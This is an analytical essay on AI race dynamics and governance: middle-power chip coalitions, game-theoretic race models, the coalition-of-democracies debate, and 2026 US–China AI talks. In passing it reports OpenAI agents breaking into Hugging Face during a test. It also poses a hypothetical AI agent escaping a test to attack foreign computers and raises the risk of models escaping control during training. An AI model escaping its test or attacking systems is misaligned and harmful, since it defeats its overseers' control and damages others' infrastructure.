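The agreement proposed by Conjecture and ControlAI could start without either superpower. Members would stop selling AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and would restrict imports of those countries' AI services. As an outsider's research became more dangerous, members would move together to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they would claim a right of self-defence. The agreement would fix the response to each step in advance, so outsiders would know what to expect and could not easily single out one member for retaliation.

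The penalties would begin only when members had at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population. This threshold protects the first countries to sign, which would otherwise provoke a superpower before they were strong enough to resist it. It also prevents a club of rich democracies from imposing the penalties alone. The EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and South Korea together have more than a quarter of world GDP but only about 9 percent of the population. They would need India or several other populous countries to join, and India has just moved closer to the United States by signing both Pax Silica declarations.

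Neither figure measures control over chips. A coalition could pass both tests without the Netherlands, home to ASML, or Taiwan, home to TSMC, but it would have little to withhold. With them, it could do real damage to the United States, because American chip designers depend on both companies. But Taiwan relies on American weapons and support against China, which gives it strong reasons not to join an embargo of the United States. Dutch and Taiwanese chip firms also use American technology, so Washington could retaliate through the same supply chain.

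In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht credits the proposal with an honest account of how much pressure would be needed, including threats to sabotage an ally's critical digital infrastructure. But Leicht sees no way that an American government would let another country dictate its AI policy, because defying foreigners would be an easy political win at home.

Another critic pointed out that the United States could press coalition members one at a time, offering each a reason to leave early, instead of confronting them all together. One of the plan's designers called this a good point that the first version had not had time to address, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. Such penalties might hold the coalition together but would make governments more reluctant to sign. The designer also said the plan only works if middle powers become deeply convinced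 that superintelligence is dangerous, either because it might escape human control or because the United States or China might use it to dominate them.

The plan also depends on timing. Its designers accept that a superpower might endure complete economic isolation for long enough to reach superintelligence, if it believed it was close and would gain a permanent advantage over everyone else.

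## Whether an AI safety club slows or speeds the race

A club that withholds chips from outsiders could give its members time to make AI safer. It could also convince the outsiders that they are in a race they have to win. The argument that a club would reduce the danger has four premises:

1. Members control an input that outsiders need.
2. Members use their lead to do safety work.
3. Outsiders cannot close the gap in the meantime.
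4. Being shut out does not make outsiders try much harder.

If all four premises are true, members can be careful, and a disaster becomes less likely. Two mathematical models of technology races help show how much this conclusion depends on each premise.

### What a lead is worth

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so caution slows it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is its chance of avoiding a disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one.

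Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each other team, where *e* is that team's enmity towards the winner. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team with no enmity therefore doesn't mind who wins, while for a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When every team knows how capable the others are, the leader can afford a safety level of

*s* = Δ / *e*

up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team. Suppose the lead is 0.4 and enmity is 0.8, so the leader chooses 0.5. The second team could overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.1, for an expected payoff of about 0.1. If it lets the leader win, it has an even chance of getting 0.2, which is also worth 0.1. It therefore gains nothing by cutting corners. If the leader were any more careful, overtaking would pay.

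The second team's enmity thus limits how careful the leader can be. A club can increase the lead, Δ, by withholding chips, but it may also increase the enmity, *e*. Suppose chip controls raise the lead from 0.4 to 0.5 but double the enmity from 0.5 to 1. The leader's safety falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and the chance of disaster rises from 20 to 50 percent. In this model, controls help only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase the enmity.

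Armstrong and colleagues also derive the average risk when each team's capability is random. If capability can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
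| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Fewer teams and less hostility between them both reduce the risk. The race is safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is, partly because a leader that learns a rival is close behind will cut corners to stay ahead.

### When luck matters

Research is less predictable than that model allows. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. If one state's score is ahead by *d*, its chance of winning is

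1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *d*))

where *m* measures how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.2, a state has a 55 percent chance of winning if *m* is 1 and a 98 percent chance if *m* is 20.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety can greatly improve a state's chance of winning. When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart but cut safety drastically if they are close. On balance, states are safer knowing each other's capabilities than knowing only their own, except when the race is very decisive.

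Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology iterates on an existing one, and low decisiveness when researchers have to search widely for an idea that works. Much recent progress in AI has come from adding compute and refining known methods, which suggests a fairly decisive race. If so, it could be dangerous for two close rivals to learn exactly how close they are.

But secrecy can also lead a state to overestimate its rival. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. A club that cuts off contact with an outsider makes this mistake more likely.

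The race is also more dangerous when the loser's conduct has a large effect on everyone's safety compared with the winner's conduct. An outsider some months behind a careful club could still cause an AI catastrophe that hurt the club's members, so their caution would protect them less.

Neither model includes a club. In both, each competitor is a single actor in a single race, and safety work always slows it down. In practice, some safety work also makes AI more reliable and so more useful, which makes caution less of a disadvantage than it is in the models.

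### Going without the chips

Members control an input that most outside countries need. Besides TSMC, ASML and the American chip designers, MIRI points to SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, the Korean and American companies that dominate the market for the fast memory AI chips need.

The main exception is China, the outsider best able to build its own supply. It also seems willing to go without some of the chips on offer. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the chips licensed for sale to China were still not moving. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it tried to develop its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind.

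If Bessent is right, a club can still slow China down by withholding chips, but it can't get much in exchange for chips that China has decided to do without.

MIRI also warns that better algorithms reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs. It expects a country short of compute to take many years to offset a coalition's advantage through better algorithms. China would probably need less time, because it already has far more compute and more researchers than most countries.

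### A lead that members might not use

The premise that members will use their lead for safety work is currently the weakest of the four. Chip controls give companies in member states more time but don't require them to spend it on safety. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second-ranked team, wherever that team is. The closest rival of a leading American company is usually another American company. Even with a two-year lead over China, neither company could slow down if the other could overtake it within weeks.

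A club could solve this problem by requiring all its members' developers to do the same safety work. Armstrong and colleagues likewise recommend building trust between teams, agreeing on common aims and merging projects. But developers inside the club would face competition from outsiders that skipped the work. MIRI expects companies inside to complain about being undercut and companies outside to lobby their governments not to join.

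The United States would have the most influence over such a club, and it has reasons besides safety to want a lead in AI. Bessent said in November that American developers needed to maintain their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. That concern makes it harder to give up much of the lead for safety. To accept a delay of a few months, officials would have to believe that their own companies' models were dangerous too, or that the delay would not let China catch up.

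### How long a lead lasts

Suppose a club starts seven months ahead of its main outsider, roughly the average gap between the best American and Chinese models since 2023. Each year the club can do safety work that the outsider doesn't match, which shortens the club's lead by three months. It does this work only if it would still be at least one month ahead at the end of the year, and otherwise it races.

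The club also restricts the outsider's access to chips. For the first two years the outsider runs short of them, and the club's lead grows. But the restrictions also make the outsider's own chip industry grow faster, and after two years it begins to catch up. All the figures are illustrative.

| Year | Change in lead from chip controls (months) | Lead at year's end with controls | Lead at year's end without controls |
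|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | +2 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 3 | 1, no safety work |
| 4 | −3 | 0, no safety work | 1, no safety work |
| 5 | −4 | 4 months behind, no safety work | 1, no safety work |

Controls give the club time for three years of safety work instead of two. By the end of the fifth year, however, they leave it four months behind the outsider, when it would otherwise have been one month ahead. They are worth adopting if the most dangerous systems arrive within about three years, or if the extra work solves an important problem, but not if those systems arrive in the fifth year and the outsider is careless.

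The outcome depends heavily on what the outsider does about safety. If it did two months of safety work for every three the club did, the club would lose only one month of lead a year. Even without chip controls, the club could then keep working on safety for six years before its lead fell to one month. The outsider's own models would also be safer. An agreement to share the burden could therefore give the club more time than the controls would, provided the club could check that the outsider was doing the work.

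The outsider could also catch up faster than assumed in the table. Chinese developers can learn from published research or train their models to imitate American ones. MIRI also worries about researchers moving abroad, since relatively few people can advance frontier AI. Its proposed ban on helping with restricted research abroad might keep some from leaving, but it would have little effect on experts the outsider already has.

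### Does exclusion make outsiders try harder?

A country targeted by a club's chip controls may see them as an attempt to hold it down, even if the club's members regard them as a precaution. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that what one side considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other. Officials who feel under attack are more likely to fund a crash programme and to treat safety tests as dispensable.

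Supporters of controls can answer that China was already trying hard. In 2017, five years before the United States restricted chip exports to China, the Chinese government published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. If Chinese leaders already regarded an American victory as close to the worst outcome, the controls could have added little enmity. The controls probably did more to redirect China's effort towards making chips than to create that effort.

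The danger also depends on how capable the outsider is. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models a state that has fallen behind. If that state is only moderately hostile or not very capable, it uses a risky technology only if it catches up. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the model, a wider gap between the rivals lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. A state that is losing and dreads its rival's victory has a reason to take the risk.

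A club is therefore safer to use against a country with few chips and few researchers, or one that could tolerate the club's success. China has many capable researchers, so the result there depends mostly on how hostile the relationship is. Clear terms for regaining access would help by giving an outsider something to gain from being careful.

### The dispute over a coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the best-known advocate of a coalition of democracies. In an October 2024 essay, he proposed that democracies secure their chip supply, develop AI quickly and block or delay their adversaries' access to chips. They would offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported them, until even their adversaries found it better to stop competing. Amodei bases his argument on the fear that an authoritarian government could use powerful AI to dominate its own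 people and other countries. Anthropic would also gain commercially if its Chinese competitors were short of chips, but that doesn't make the fear unreasonable.

The physicist Max Tegmark replied the same month that if such an entente won the race, it would lose control of its AI along with everyone else, because researchers were closer to building superhuman AI than to knowing how to control it. He wanted the United States and China, each out of self-interest, to stop their own companies from building uncontrollable AI while continuing to develop narrower tools. The two countries could then press others to do the same.

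*The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) describes a June 2026 essay in which Amodei addressed part of this objection. He asked for binding rules, after years in which Anthropic had argued mainly for transparency. Under his proposal, independent testers would examine powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Governments could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed.

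If the coalition adopted these rules, its members would have to use some of their lead for safety. But a rule on deployment comes too late if a model escapes its developer's control during training or testing. Tegmark's objection still applies to those stages. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did so during a test.

Ryan, writing for the Toda Peace Institute, supports the tests but objects to the closed group. Inspectors need to see the places where the risks are, and many of those will be outside the coalition. Countries are also less likely to follow rules they did not help write. Developing countries with weak health systems and cyber defences are among the most exposed to AI-assisted attacks, but Ryan says Amodei mentions them only as recipients of benefits.

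Ryan prefers the example of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA's inspections, which governments designed for rivals as well as friends. Under this approach, governments would begin with a United Nations process on how to verify AI rules. Ryan concedes that broad negotiations can fail. Talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft text.

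The nuclear record partly supports both sides. The treaty and the inspections were open to almost every state, but a small group of suppliers made inspections a condition of buying nuclear goods. An AI coalition could similarly use access to its chips to support wider rules, but only if outsiders could qualify for that access.

MIRI also thinks an incomplete coalition can succeed, but its coalition includes both the United States and China. It cites Iran and North Korea as examples of how countries deal with states that pursue dangerous technology despite international opposition. North Korea is a worrying example because it built its bombs despite sanctions, and MIRI believes a single superintelligence project could kill everyone. MIRI responds that such a project would run short of chips.

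MIRI acknowledges that even this coalition could break down if an outsider rushed to build superintelligence and members doubted they could stop it. Some members might then abandon the agreement and join the race. This danger would be far greater for an allied club without China, since China has more compute than any other outsider.

### Washington and Beijing talk directly

Rivals can also negotiate without a club. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the lagging state gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize for winning is large, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between the states is neither too wide nor too narrow. This is probably because a state close behind would rather try to win, while a leader far ahead sees little need to share its discoveries. Chip controls might therefore make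 such a deal easier or harder, depending on how much they change the gap.

The United States and China have not tried anything so ambitious. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan. Before Xi's visit to Washington that September, US and Chinese economic officials talked in New York about sharing information on AI risks and warning each other early of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

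On 24 September, during the visit, Trump played down the idea of AI guardrails with China. "I want to leave it exactly where it is," he said, adding that China's position was the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Yet within two days both governments had announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

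The White House did not define an incident. It said that the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese version quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still uses "AI". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, insisted that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

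The channel could still be valuable. If an American AI agent escaped a test and attacked Chinese computers, a prompt call might persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. The information risks described in the race models apply less to such calls, because a government can report an accident without revealing how close it is to winning. But the channel does not slow the race, just as the nuclear hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to in 1963 did not reduce their arsenals.

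Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, Trump said he would not allow strong regulation.

The next day Bessent gave more detail, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that no major military operation should begin without them. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how this would work. An army could satisfy the wording by having an officer approve a list of targets that the software had chosen.

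The proposed allied clubs have detailed rules and penalties but would probably start without China, while direct talks with China have produced almost no rules and no inspections or penalties. Each approach could supply some of what the other lacks, but China may resent being the target of a club while it takes part in talks as an equal.

### Did pressure bring about the talks?

In public, the United States was the reluctant side, whereas China should have been if pressure on it had produced the statements. In September, Xi called for keeping AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described much the same contrast in Shenzhen. Trump had ruled out guardrails in September but was endorsing minimal ones two months later, a change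 that pressure on China can't explain.

The summer's AI incidents are a more likely cause. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* says the September announcement came after weeks of growing calls for stricter regulation from technology and political figures. The order of events fits, but no official has publicly given the incidents as the reason.

Pressure might still have influenced China more slowly. A trailing country has more to gain from rules that restrain the leading one, so the chip controls may have made Xi more interested in safeguards. But China had already called for controllable AI in official principles in 2019, three years before the controls. And China gave up little when Xi made his public appeals, so they are weak evidence of what Beijing would accept in a binding agreement.

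There is also little sign that pressure prevented an agreement. The United States tightened its chip controls on 16 November, and the leaders still met three days later. Bessent said competition over AI would not affect their understanding on military use. They might have agreed on more without the new controls, but the May talks, held months earlier, had also ended without a signed agreement.

On this evidence, pressure made little difference to whether the two governments talked. Most of the pressure was American rather than allied, and none of the reported terms involve Pax Silica or the network of safety institutes. A better test would be to offer to relax the chip controls in return for a major concession, such as letting inspectors into Chinese data centres. Washington has not publicly made that offer, so nobody knows whether Beijing would accept it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again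 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
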